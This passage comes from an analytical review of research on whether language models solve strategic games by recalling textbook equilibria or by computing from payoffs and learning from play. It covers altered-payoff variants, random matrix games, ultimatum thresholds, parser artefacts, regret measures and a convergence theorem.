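- from scissors: p − r

Player 1 cannot exploit Player 2 when all three moves have the same expected payoff. This happens only if r = p and s = 3r, so the equilibrium is 0.2 rock, 0.2 paper and 0.6 scissors. A player who still chooses each move a third of the time can now be exploited. Against an opponent who always plays paper, that player gains 1 point with scissors, ties with paper and loses 3 points with rock, an average loss of two thirds of a point per round.

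An altered-payoff variant is a familiar game whose payoffs are changed so that the textbook answer is no longer the best one. A model that recalls the equilibrium should keep giving the old answer, while one that computes it from the payoffs should find the new one. In the experiments so far, many models have given neither answer.

### New names and new payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including three versions of Claude Sonnet, on this variant of rock-paper-scissors in games of 24 rounds. It also tested them on a version that reversed which move beats which, so that scissors beat rock, and on a version with both changes.

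Reversing the moves had little effect on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. Mistral Large, and to a lesser extent DeepSeek R1, adapted more slowly and less consistently. The reversed game is a limited test of recall because its equilibrium is still to play each move one third of the time. A player who wrongly remembered that rock beats scissors would lose points only when trying to exploit a predictable opponent.

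When the rock-paper result counted triple, many models still played each move about a third of the time. They may have been recalling the equilibrium of the standard game, but they may also have noticed the new payoffs, failed to solve the game and fallen back on an even mix. The version with both changes was the hardest, especially for Mistral Large and some of the models that reasoned before answering.

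Scores are a poor guide to whether a model adapted. Two copies of a model that use the same mix of moves average zero points against each other, and every move averages zero against an opponent playing the equilibrium mix. A shift towards the moves with higher rewards, which Georgousis and colleagues also treat as a sign of adaptation, can be a shift away from equilibrium. Paper can win 3 points and is the best reply to a player who chooses each move a third of the time, yet its share falls from a third to a fifth in equilibrium. The share of scissors rises most, although scissors never wins more than 1 point.

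The researchers made similar variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their standard game, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 1. The altered-payoff variant raises the reward for mutual cooperation to 6 and lowers the lone defector's to 4. This makes cooperation the better response to a cooperator and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. A renamed variant keeps the original payoffs but calls the actions "stag" and "hare". A joint variant changes both the payoffs and the names, which makes it the textbook Stag Hunt.

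The paper appears to have swapped its results for the renamed and joint variants. In its table for the renamed game, pairs that always cooperated scored 96 points in 16 rounds, or 6 a round, which only the Stag Hunt payoffs allow. In its table for the joint variant, such pairs scored 64 points, or 4 a round, as they would in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table below corrects for this and shows how often each model cooperated with a copy of itself when the prompt gave no advice on how to reason.

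| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, usual names | Prisoner's Dilemma, "stag" and "hare" | Stag Hunt payoffs, "cooperate" and "defect" | Stag Hunt, usual names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

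Each figure comes from only five runs, and results often differed greatly between runs. One or two runs could account for a change such as Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 60% to 30%.

Georgousis and colleagues take the perfect Stag Hunt scores of the models in the first row as evidence of sensitivity to the new incentives. But these models had cooperated just as often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they earned more points without changing their play. They cooperated in only about a tenth of rounds against a program that always defected, which shows that they could defect in response to their partner's behaviour, but not that they would have responded to a change in the payoffs.

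Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking gives better evidence of payoff reasoning. It never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it cooperated in 60% of rounds when the payoffs were changed and the wording was not. The paper describes the Claude 4 models as unstable, yet this one changed its play in the direction the payoffs favoured. When the choices were also renamed "stag" and "hare", it cooperated every time, perhaps because the names helped it recognise the game.

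Correcting the swap also overturns Georgousis and colleagues' conclusion that renaming the actions made models much slower to work out how a simple program was playing. They measure this by the round from which a model does at least as well as its opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. Against a program that plays the equilibrium of a single round, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached this point at about round 2 in both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It took until round 14 only with the Stag Hunt payoffs.

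### Random games without names

All of these variants still resemble games a model may have read about. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this resemblance in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* by generating payoff tables at random. The games had no names or stories, and one player's gain was always the other's loss. The model had to give a mix of moves for each player.

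Random games rarely have an answer that a model could have memorised, but the researchers could still score each reply by its exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by changing their strategies. Let A be the table of Player 1's payoffs, and let **p** and **q** be the two players' mixes. Then:

exploitability = max<sub>i</sub> (A**q**)<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>j</sub> (**p**<sup>T</sup>A)<sub>j</sub>

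The first term is Player 1's payoff from the best single move against **q**. The second is Player 1's payoff from **p** when Player 2 chooses the most damaging reply. The two are equal only in equilibrium, where exploitability is zero.

In the rock-paper-scissors variant above, suppose both players choose each move a third of the time. Either player could then earn 2/3 of a point on average by switching to paper, so exploitability, the sum of the two gains, is 4/3. Nie and colleagues divide this figure by twice the range of the payoffs so that games with large and small stakes are comparable. Payoffs here run from −3 to 3, so the score is (4/3)/12, or about 0.11. They count a score below 0.10 as a success, so a model that gave the textbook answer would narrowly fail.

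The researchers' main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights. It had four attempts at each game, and they counted the best one. They also tested two simple rules that need no language model. One gives every move the same probability, and the other always picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Player | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games | 7×7 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
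| The same model, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Equal probabilities | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Least bad worst outcome | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| After training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| After training on exploitability scores | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

Before extra training, the model did far worse than the second rule, which only requires comparing numbers. In the 5×5 games it did no better than a player who ignored the payoffs. The researchers suggest that the solved examples lowered its performance because the model matched the new game to a template instead of calculating, perhaps by copying the form of an earlier answer. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

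Some models learned from random 2×2 and 3×3 games with their solutions, while others saw no solutions and received only a reward for low exploitability. Both groups improved on 5×5 games, a size they had not trained on, but the reward-only method was unreliable, with success rates of 58%, 40% and 14% in three training runs. Counting only the first attempt, the models trained on solutions succeeded in 33% of 5×5 games and the original model in none. After the same training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 61%, counting the best of four attempts.

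The trained models seem to have learned a procedure for solving games. Reordering a game's rows and columns or adding a constant to every payoff hardly affected the quality of their answers. The researchers also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding moves that no sensible player would use. Models trained on solutions still succeeded in 95% of these games, compared with 1% of ordinary random 12×12 games. When the researchers instead surrounded a 3×3 game with random payoffs, which changes the equilibrium, the success rate was 6%, so the models weren't just recognising a small familiar block in the corner of the table.

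Nie and colleagues conclude that the original model's success on named games comes from recall. This is plausible because a model that fails on most 2×2 games is unlikely to have a general method for solving them. But the named and random games differ in more than familiarity. A model could find the equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma with two comparisons, while many of the random games require exact fractional probabilities for both players. Named games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma also allow both players to gain or lose together, unlike the random ones. A closer test would use games of equal difficulty and vary only whether the model could recognise them. The paper also gives no table of scores for the named games, so readers can't compare the two kinds game by game.

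The answer format is another limit. The model had to reply only with lists of probabilities in JSON, a strict data format, so it had no room to show its working. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, produced a valid reply only 8% of the time and solved about 1% of the games. The researchers sensibly decline to treat this as a measure of its reasoning. The format could also explain part of the smaller model's failure.

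A 9-billion-parameter model that answers immediately is also a poor guide to frontier models, which can reason at length before replying. Standard software solves games like these easily, so a model allowed to write and run code could find the equilibrium without doing the arithmetic itself.

### Bargaining when rejection pays

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* applies altered payoffs to games that researchers commonly use with people. Its SILICA test suite has four versions of each:

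- C0 is the standard game.
- C1 has a new cover story and new names for the actions, with the same payoffs.
- C2 changes the wording and shifts the numbers.
- C3 changes the payoffs so that the result known from human experiments no longer pays.

In the C3 Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is always the better choice. The C3 naming game rewards mismatches instead of matches. In the standard 11–20 game, each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives that amount, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one point less than the other player. The C3 version gives the bonus for asking for more than the other player.

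The ultimatum game, with 100 points to split, gives the most detailed results. In the standard version, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but people commonly reject offers below about a third. In C3, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject anything below 40.

A responder using the human threshold would accept an offer between 30 and 40 points, while one following the payoffs would reject it. Both would reject offers below 30 and accept offers above 40, so only the offers in between distinguish them. At first the models also made the offers, and seven of nine never faced one between 30 and 40. The author then gave all twelve models the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each.

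| What happened to the threshold when rejection paid 40 | Number of models |
|---|---|
| It moved to where the payoffs required | 1 |
| It moved part of the way | 2 |
| It moved the wrong way | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| It appeared only in the altered game, near the human value | 1 |
| The model had no threshold in the altered game | 3 |

Only R1-Distill, the model with special training in reasoning, succeeded. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of cases and accepted offers of 40 or more. This is good evidence that its choices depended on the stated payoffs, because under the human threshold it would have accepted 33 and 37. But the test included only one reasoning model, so it can't show that reasoning training caused the success.

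Some of the other labels are harsher than the results justify. Qwen2.5-7B counts as having moved only part of the way, from 33 to 40. If these figures are the highest offers it usually rejected, it lost nothing by stopping at 40, where accepting and rejecting give the same payoff. Mistral counts as having moved the wrong way because it rejected fewer offers when rejection became more valuable, but its threshold fell from 50 to 45, which is closer to the best value for the altered game.

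Qwen3-32B seemed to adopt the human threshold. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which were 7 and 3 points less than the 40 it would have received for rejecting them. The author calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary. But Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard game, where a memory of how people play should have been at least as useful. The change in payoffs evidently made it start rejecting low offers. It may then have used a remembered threshold or compared the offers with 40 too imprecisely.

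Several models followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejection would have earned it 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected almost every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more. A model that did this in the altered game would make the right choice for at least six of the nine offers, even if its choices did not depend on the payoffs. An average rejection rate can therefore fail to distinguish a model that responds to the payoffs from one that does not, so the model's responses to each offer are needed.

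### Defection in the last round

The altered Prisoner's Dilemma produced a more specific sign of recall. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is a well-known strategy in the standard game because the partner can no longer retaliate. But in the altered game, cooperation gives a higher payoff in every round, including the last.

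This pattern is hard to explain by the other routes. The payoffs favour cooperation, and the record contains only cooperation. A preference for the word that stands for defection should have appeared in earlier rounds too. Qwen3-32B seems to have applied a lesson about last rounds to a game where it did not hold, though it may have learned that lesson from many kinds of text besides game theory. Two of the other nine models with usable results also defected at the end without an incentive.

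Even here, the model followed the payoffs in 68% of final rounds, so the remembered lesson changed only some of its moves.

A model's step-by-step reasoning does not necessarily show whether it recalled an equilibrium or computed it from the payoffs. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 100% to about 1% when it was told to think step by step. The model might have compared the payoffs or recalled that defection is the textbook answer, and both lead to the same move in the standard game.

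An experimenter also has to check that a change in play comes from the payoffs. Just reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered cooperation by 58 points for Qwen3-14B and 40 points for Llama 3.1. An experimenter who changed the payoffs and the order together could mistake a bias toward one list position for reasoning about payoffs.

### Groups rewarded for disagreeing

The altered naming game, in which agents earn points for choosing different names, is directly relevant to the dispute about conventions. Agents should move away from a shared name if they reason from the payoffs or learn from results, but they would keep matching if they had memorised how naming games end or were biased towards the same label.

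*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that rewarding mismatches did not reverse the finding that groups form conventions. This counts against the idea that the groups agreed because agreement was rewarded. It does less to distinguish recall from label preference, because SILICA's shuffled lists had already shown that these models prefer the same name. The result also leaves open whether groups agreed more slowly or less often when mismatches were rewarded.

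SILICA also tests whether models recognise the games, but recognition predicted none of the behavioural results. For example, whether a model could name the ultimatum game did not predict whether it would follow the altered payoffs. With only twelve models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The author states that the results do not establish how frontier models behave. The only reasoning model succeeded, which is another reason not to assume that frontier models would fail as the other models did.

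### Parsing errors that look like strategy

A researcher has to know that a model made a move before asking why it did. Software called a parser converts each reply into a move, and many parsers substitute a fixed move when they can't read the reply.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that moves substituted by their parser had undermined their own earlier results. They had run 1,855 games with seven models and limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Some models, especially Kimi K2 Thinking, used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The parser then filled in a move without recording the substitution.

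In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the substitute move was defection, which replaced 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves (78%). In the original data, cooperation across all models fell to 76% in later rounds, as if the players had begun to defect more often. Among genuine replies, cooperation stayed at about 89%.

The same fault made Kimi K2 seem to have found the equilibrium in auction rounds where it had not made a bid. Each bidder had a private value for the item, and the equilibrium was to bid half that value. The parser used exactly this bid whenever it couldn't read a reply, which happened for 88.8% of Kimi K2's replies.

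In a bluffing game, the parsing errors looked like learning. Each player drew a number from 1 to 6 and claimed to have a number at least that high, and the opponent could challenge the claim. The first version of the study reported that when players held a 3 or less, their bluffing rate converged on an equilibrium value of 34%. The recorded rate was 34.4% in the last two rounds, but the parser's substitute move was never a bluff, which lowered the average. Among genuine replies, the rate was 51.5%.

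The 34% target was also wrong, because the researchers had calculated it from payoffs that differed from those in the software. For the software's payoffs, they found an equilibrium in which players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3 or more. The bluffing rate for numbers up to 3 is therefore two thirds.

Even a correct average bluffing rate would not have shown equilibrium play, because a player who bluffed two thirds of the time whether it had a 1, a 2 or a 3 would have the right average but the wrong strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked which numbers the models bluffed with, and every model they could test departed from the equilibrium. A single bluffing rate fitted to each model predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium they tried.

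The original study also wrongly reported that two models stopped bluffing entirely when the researchers reworded the rules. The records of the reworded games lacked a field that the analysis needed, and the software reported the missing result as zero. In the corrected figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three wordings, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 8% to at least 65% when the wording changed.

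In a repeated game, if the parser records a defection that a model never chose, the other player sees it and may retaliate. Deleting the false move afterwards doesn't undo that response. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that games against silent opponents had distorted the ratings of models whose own replies were complete, so they recalculated those ratings from valid games only.

A token limit is especially risky in studies of recall and payoff reasoning, because the models that reason longest are the most likely to reach it before giving a move. If a substitute move is recorded in place of the missing reply, reasoning could seem to harm play, or to improve it if the substitute happens to be the equilibrium move. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now check every recorded move against the model's raw reply and count it as valid only if the two match.

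## Learning from the history of play

A model that changes its play from round to round may not be learning, even when every move is recorded correctly. If it had memorised tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the other player's last move, it would react in every round without learning anything, because it would follow the same rule in round 100 as in round 2.

### What would count as learning

Three findings together would be good evidence that a model learns from the history:

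- Its later moves depend on earlier results, so a different record leads to different play.
- It does better as the rounds go on.
- The improvement extends to opponents or payoffs that no remembered strategy fits.

Reacting to a partner's last move is not enough when the partner alternates. If the partner in the F/J game switches between F and J every round, a player that copies the partner's last letter mismatches every time from the second round on and loses 50 points a round. A player that learned the pattern would gain 100 points a round.

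A rising score can also mislead, because the other player may be the one learning. A player who always picks F will score better as its partner gradually learns to pick F too.

The last condition matters because a model could remember several strategies and switch between them. It might improve against a tit-for-tat opponent by recognising the strategy and recalling the best reply. The model would then have learned which opponent it faced, but it would already have known how to play against it. Georgousis and colleagues measured how quickly models caught up with simple programs, and a model could have caught up in this way.

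### Regret

A common measure of learning in repeated games is regret, the gap between what a player earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the player's move in round t, b<sub>t</sub> the opponent's move, and u the player's payoff. After T rounds:

Regret<sub>T</sub> = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> u(a, b<sub>t</sub>) − Σ<sub>t</sub> u(a<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>)

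Suppose the partner plays F seven times and J three times in ten rounds of the F/J game. Always playing F would have earned 7 × 100 − 3 × 50 = 550 points. A player that matched its partner in five rounds earned 250, so its regret is 300 points, or 30 a round.

An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponents do. Total regret can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, a game four times as long has twice the total regret and half the average regret per round.

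As every player's average regret approaches zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, the combinations of moves occur at frequencies that leave no player able to gain by committing in advance to one fixed move. For example, two players might match on F in half the rounds and on J in the other half. Each earns an average of 100 points a round, but a player who always chose F while the partner's moves stayed the same would earn only 25. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium of the stage game, in which the players choose independently.

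In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, vanishing regret does lead to a Nash equilibrium. Let v be Player 1's average payoff, and let **p** and **q** be the frequencies with which the two players have used their moves. If A is again the table of Player 1's payoffs, then:

- Player 1's average regret is max<sub>i</sub> (A**q**)<sub>i</sub> − v
- Player 2's average regret is v − min<sub>j</sub> (**p**<sup>T</sup>A)<sub>j</sub>

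Adding these cancels v and leaves the exploitability of **p** and **q**, the measure that Nie and colleagues used. If both regrets approach zero, so does exploitability, and the frequencies approach equilibrium. Two no-regret players could therefore reach the equilibrium mix in rock-paper-scissors without knowing it in advance.

However, a player can have low regret without learning. Two copies of a model that always pick F because of a label preference have no regret from the first round on. A player that always defects because it remembers that defection is the textbook answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma also has no regret.

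A player can have high regret while doing well. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and a lone defector gets 5, two players who always cooperate each build up 2 points of regret per round. The regret formula keeps the partner's moves fixed, so it ignores the retaliation that a defection might provoke.

### GPT-4 as a no-regret learner

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4 and several other models that are now old. In each round, a model assigned a probability to every option and then saw the loss for each one, including those it had not favoured. The prompt listed these losses for all earlier rounds and included an instruction to use them, but no explanation of how to do so and no mention of regret.

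The researchers also had models play repeated games without showing them the payoff table. Each model saw only what each of its possible moves would have earned in earlier rounds, given how the others played. The games included six well-known types and 100 random games with three or four players. The models' average regret fell in most of the games and was often lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms.

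This is fairly good evidence of learning, because the models had little to recognise. They saw neither the game's name nor its rules, and a random game has no textbook answer. They did have more help than most players, because they found out what their other moves would have earned.

The statistical tests are less convincing, since average regret can fall steadily towards a number above zero. It can also fall slowly. In one test with 500 rounds of random losses, where GPT-4o saw running totals instead of the full record, its total regret grew roughly as t<sup>0.85</sup>, compared with t<sup>0.6</sup> for one of the standard algorithms. At these rates, making the game ten times as long would reduce average regret by about 30% for GPT-4o and 60% for the algorithm.

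Park and colleagues then looked for cases where GPT-4 would fail. It easily handled a fixed pattern in which the better of two options alternated, which defeats an algorithm that always picks the option with the best total so far. But it failed when the losses were less regular. In each round, one option had a random loss between 9 and 10, the other had a loss that shrank over time, and the options swapped these roles every round. The better option still alternated every round from the third onward, but the researchers found no sign that GPT-4's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

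GPT-4 also failed against an adversary that saw its probabilities and then assigned a loss of 10 to the option it favoured and 0 to the other. The two losses add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed option loses at most 5 a round on average. A player who keeps putting 90% on one option has an expected loss of 9 a round, so its regret grows by at least 4 a round. Few opponents in ordinary games can see a player's probabilities and set its losses in response.

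The researchers suggest that pretraining on everyday text could produce a no-regret learner. Their example is a passage reporting that someone clicked on film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, followed by a survey answer naming film B as the favourite. The clicks are a noisy sign of a preference that the text doesn't state directly. Under several assumptions, including normally distributed noise, they prove that a flexible enough model trained to predict such answers would choose the option a with the smallest value of

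Σ<sub>i</sub> ℓ<sub>i</sub>(a) + η<sub>t</sub>ε(a)

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub>(a) is the loss from option a in round i, ε(a) is random noise, and η<sub>t</sub> sets the size of the noise. This rule is follow-the-perturbed-leader, a known no-regret algorithm.

If this explanation is right, a model could learn from the history of a game without having been trained on text about game theory. Park and colleagues call it hypothetical, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4. With fitted noise levels, the rule predicted GPT-4's regret well where GPT-4 succeeded, but not in the two cases where it failed. GPT-4's explanations tended to mention averaging past results and choosing partly at random. That fits the rule, but a model trained on text about no-regret algorithms might produce the same explanations.

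### Predicting the partner before moving

Measuring regret does not always reveal a failure to learn, as in an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game where each player prefers a different option. If both choose one option, Player 1 gets 10 points and Player 2 gets 7. If both choose the other, these payoffs are reversed, and if their choices differ, neither gets anything. Players who take turns getting their preferred option average 8.5 points each per round.

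When its partner alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing the one it preferred. A player who always does this averages 5 points a round but has no regret, because always choosing the other option would average only 3.5.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly after a few rounds. It began to alternate too when they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. The history of play had already contained the necessary information, but GPT-4 hadn't used it to choose its moves until it was asked to predict first.

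### A theorem about predicting and responding

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, sets out conditions under which players who predict and respond will end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof builds on work by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who proved a similar result in 1993 for players who always choose the best reply to their beliefs. Kang calls a player "reasonably reasoning" if it meets two weaker conditions:

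- **Bayesian updating:** the player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponents might be using, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each round.
- **Eventual best response:** for any margin ε, however small, there comes a round after which the player's plan for the rest of the game is always within ε of the best reply to its own beliefs.

For example, a player in the F/J game might think that its partner either always plays F or alternates, starting with F. An F in the first round fits both strategies, but a J in the second rules out "always F". From then on, the player's best reply is to alternate too.

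The condition on best responses allows for early mistakes because language models usually pick their outputs at random instead of always choosing the best one. Kang models this as a player who draws one possible opponent strategy at random, according to its current beliefs, and plays the best reply to it. If the strategies have probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, … and payoffs range from 0 to 1, this lowers the player's payoff by at most 1 − Σp<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> compared with the best plan. With two strategies, the limit is 0.18 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 when they are 99% and 1%. The randomness therefore matters less as the player becomes more certain.

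The theorem also needs what economists call a grain of truth, which means that a player's prior must not rule out anything that can actually happen. For players who draw strategies at random, Kang also assumes that each player has a finite list of possible strategies that includes the opponent's real one. The evidence must eventually rule out every other strategy on the list, except those that would not change the player's best reply.

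Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, there is almost surely a round after which future play stays within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Kang measures how close two patterns of play are by taking, for each t, the largest difference in probability for any event in the next t rounds, multiplying it by 2<sup>−t</sup>, and adding up the results, so differences in the near future count most.

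The players' predictions become accurate only along the path of play, meaning for what actually happens. Two players who always cooperate may never find out whether the other would have retaliated, and their beliefs about this can stay wrong forever. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes or determine which equilibrium the players will approach.

The theorem applies only to games in which at least one player can announce a fixed move, let the others make their best reply, and still earn at least as much as it could secure if the others were trying to minimise its payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who announces a move loses, so the theorem does not apply to that game or to the version in which rock and paper are worth 3 points.

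Kang proves a weaker result for players who predict only the next move and choose the best reply to it, as in the prompts of Akata and colleagues. If their predictions become accurate, they eventually play an equilibrium of the stage game. They cannot be expected to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection always gives a higher payoff in the current round.

### Whether the prior is stored game knowledge

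The theorem requires a prior that includes the opponent's strategy, but it doesn't matter where that prior comes from. A player who had never heard of tit-for-tat could still have a suitable one. In a game with two moves, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 fixed rules that depend only on the last round, because each rule specifies a first move and a reply to each of four outcomes. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are among them. A player who gave each rule a probability of 1/32 would have a grain of truth against any of them.

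A player who considered only the famous strategies would have no such protection against an opponent who repeats the sequence J, J, F. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so this player would never identify the opponent's strategy, however long the game lasted.

A language model's expectations before the first round come from its weights and its prompt. They are stored knowledge in a broad sense, but they don't necessarily include knowledge of game theory. In the theorem, the player learns by choosing among possibilities it already considered possible, which is closer to what Pan and colleagues called task recognition than to learning something new.

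Kang's experiments don't settle the question, because the prompts supplied much of the prior. Two copies of Qwen3.5-27B played five repeated games:

| Game | Equilibrium of a single round | Cooperative pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Matching on either option | Matching every time, on one option or by taking turns |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate, with three rounds of retaliation after a betrayal |
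| Promo: two brands set prices | Both run promotions | The brands take turns, with a two-round price war after a deviation |
| Samaritan: one player can help, the other can work or shirk | Help and shirk | Help and work, with help withdrawn for good after shirking |
| Lemons: a seller chooses quality, a buyer decides whether to buy | Low quality and no purchase | High quality and a purchase, with a three-round boycott after a bad sale |

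Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 over 20 runs. In the first method, the model chose a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the other player's move first. In the third, it only named the opponent's likely strategy from a list. Ordinary software then simulated the game with each available strategy and played the best one's move.

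Nearly all the pairs reached an equilibrium, either of a single round or of the cooperative kind. The exception was Lemons when the model chose directly, which scored 0%. Kang then described a cooperative pattern in each game's prompt and told the model to "strongly expect" the other player to follow it. The method with the planning software followed the pattern in at least 99.5% of the scored rounds, and the other two methods never did.

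The high scores are weak evidence that the model learned from the history. A model that ignored the history and repeated the strategy named in the prompt would probably have done as well, since the software worked out the reply. In another test, the players did not know the payoffs and saw only noisy rewards. The scores with the planning software fell to between 73% and 79%, but the software also worked out the payoffs, by choosing from a set of possible payoff tables that included the true one.

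The theorem also matches the experiments only loosely. Kang shows that players could identify the opponent's strategy from a short list if the opponent was already following the cooperative pattern. In the experiments, the opponent was another copy of the same system, which was still choosing its own strategy and making a new plan every round.

### How models form and use beliefs about an opponent

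Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B for something close to the theorem's two conditions. In their repeated games, each opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities, and the payoffs were random. The models saw the payoffs and the full record of play, and had to reply with a single letter. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to read each model's estimate of its opponent from the model's internal activity.

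To test Bayesian updating, Sobotka and colleagues told the models that the opponent was one of two types. If one type plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%, for example, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. The researchers compared changes in the models' internal estimates with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small.

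In round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from Llama's internal activity, and the middle moves were the hardest.

The models did even worse at choosing a best response. Llama's play closed about a third of the gap between random choice and the best possible play. Choosing the best reply to its internal estimates would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. A probe that used only the raw record of play predicted the opponent's probabilities almost as accurately as Llama's internal estimates, so a player who counted the opponent's moves and chose the best reply would probably have beaten the models.

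A bias towards one action letter explained part of the shortfall. Writing the internal estimates into the prompt changed the models' moves but did not consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-4, by contrast, had improved when it stated a prediction first. It may have had the easier task, because its partner's next move was certain and GPT-4 only had to match that move. A player facing an uncertain opponent has to weight each payoff by its probability.

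These results make it doubtful that models of this size meet the theorem's conditions when they answer without written reasoning. They do not show that the theorem is wrong, since it applies only to players who meet those conditions.

### Cooperation in network and Cournot games

Models may also avoid the stage-game equilibrium because cooperation gives higher payoffs. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two games from economics. One was a Cournot game, in which players choose quantities and each unit becomes less profitable as the total rises. With two players choosing x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, Player 1 earned x<sub>1</sub>(15 − x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>).

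In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both players choose 5 and earn 25 points each. If both choose 3.75, they each earn about 28.1. But a player who then switches to 5.625 earns 31.6 in that round, while the other earns 21.1.

Both agents started at 5. In round 2, one dropped to 4, so it earned one point less and the other earned 5 more. The other agent followed, and by round 5 both had settled on 3.75. Each agent's regret was now growing by about 3.5 points a round, although both were earning more than in the Nash equilibrium.

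The agents responded to each other. When the researchers made the opponent switch to a quantity of 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5. When the opponent cut back to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. A player with a remembered tit-for-tat strategy would respond in much the same way.

The prompt may explain much of this. In the other game, players bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each got a share in proportion to its bid. If two players both bid 0.5, the Nash equilibrium, they earned 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they still got half the capacity each but earned 0.9. The prompt for this game explained the advantage of low bids. It also told the agent to signal cooperation by bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, match low bids and punish exploitation. The agents learned to cooperate only in the sense that they followed this advice. Yao and colleagues do not print an equivalent prompt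 for the Cournot game, so it is unclear how much advice those agents had.

Other instructions led to different results. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff reached the Nash equilibrium. Agents told only to maximise their total payoff over several rounds changed their moves very slowly, and their final moves depended on their first ones.

In a ten-round Cournot game, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in round 10. It could not have learned to do this from the history of play, which contained no earlier final round. It must have reasoned from the payoffs and the number of rounds left, or remembered that cooperation often breaks down at the end of a game.

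In games with more players, cooperation depended on seeing what each of the others had done. When the agents saw only the total, they played somewhat erratically, even though the total was enough to work out their own payoffs. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a built-in notion of fairness. But agents following a rule of matching and punishing would also have had trouble, because a total hides which player has stopped cooperating.

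## Experiments that can separate recall from learning

In most experiments so far, a player using a remembered strategy would have made much the same moves as one that learned from earlier rounds. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the stated rules conflict with the record of results and see which the model follows.

### A design with four conditions

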